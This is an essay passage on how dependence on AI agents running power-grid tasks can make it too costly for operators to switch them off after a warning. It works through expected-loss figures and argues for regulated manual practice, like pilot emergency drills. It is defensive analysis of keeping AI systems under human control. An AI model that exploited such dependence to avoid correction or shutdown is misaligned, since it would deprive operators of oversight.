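Dependence can prevent a correction even if nobody becomes complacent. Suppose a partial failure at the power grid correctly raises the operators' estimate of a serious fault from 2% to 10%, and such a fault would cause $500 million in damage. The expected loss rises from $10 million to $50 million. If the agents handle nine tasks, taking them all back costs $45 million, so the operators should do it, leaving aside the annual savings they would give up. If the agents handle ten, it costs $55 million, and the same warning no longer justifies switching them off, even though the operators understand it equally well.

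The failure may still be useful. If it shows which task is at fault, the operators can take back that task alone for $10 million. If the agents go down for a day, the staff learn which jobs they can no longer do while the damage is still small. But the failure helps little unless people can isolate the fault or survive the outage. If the fault lies in how every agent behaves, the operators need the expensive remedy.

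Regular practice without AI could keep that remedy affordable. If the staff practiced all ten tasks together often enough to avoid the extra coordination costs, taking everything back would cost $10 million instead of $55 million, and the warning would easily justify spending that much. But the company would pay for the practice every year, while rivals that skipped it could charge less. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring everyone to practice, as aviation authorities already require airline pilots to train for emergencies that most will never face.
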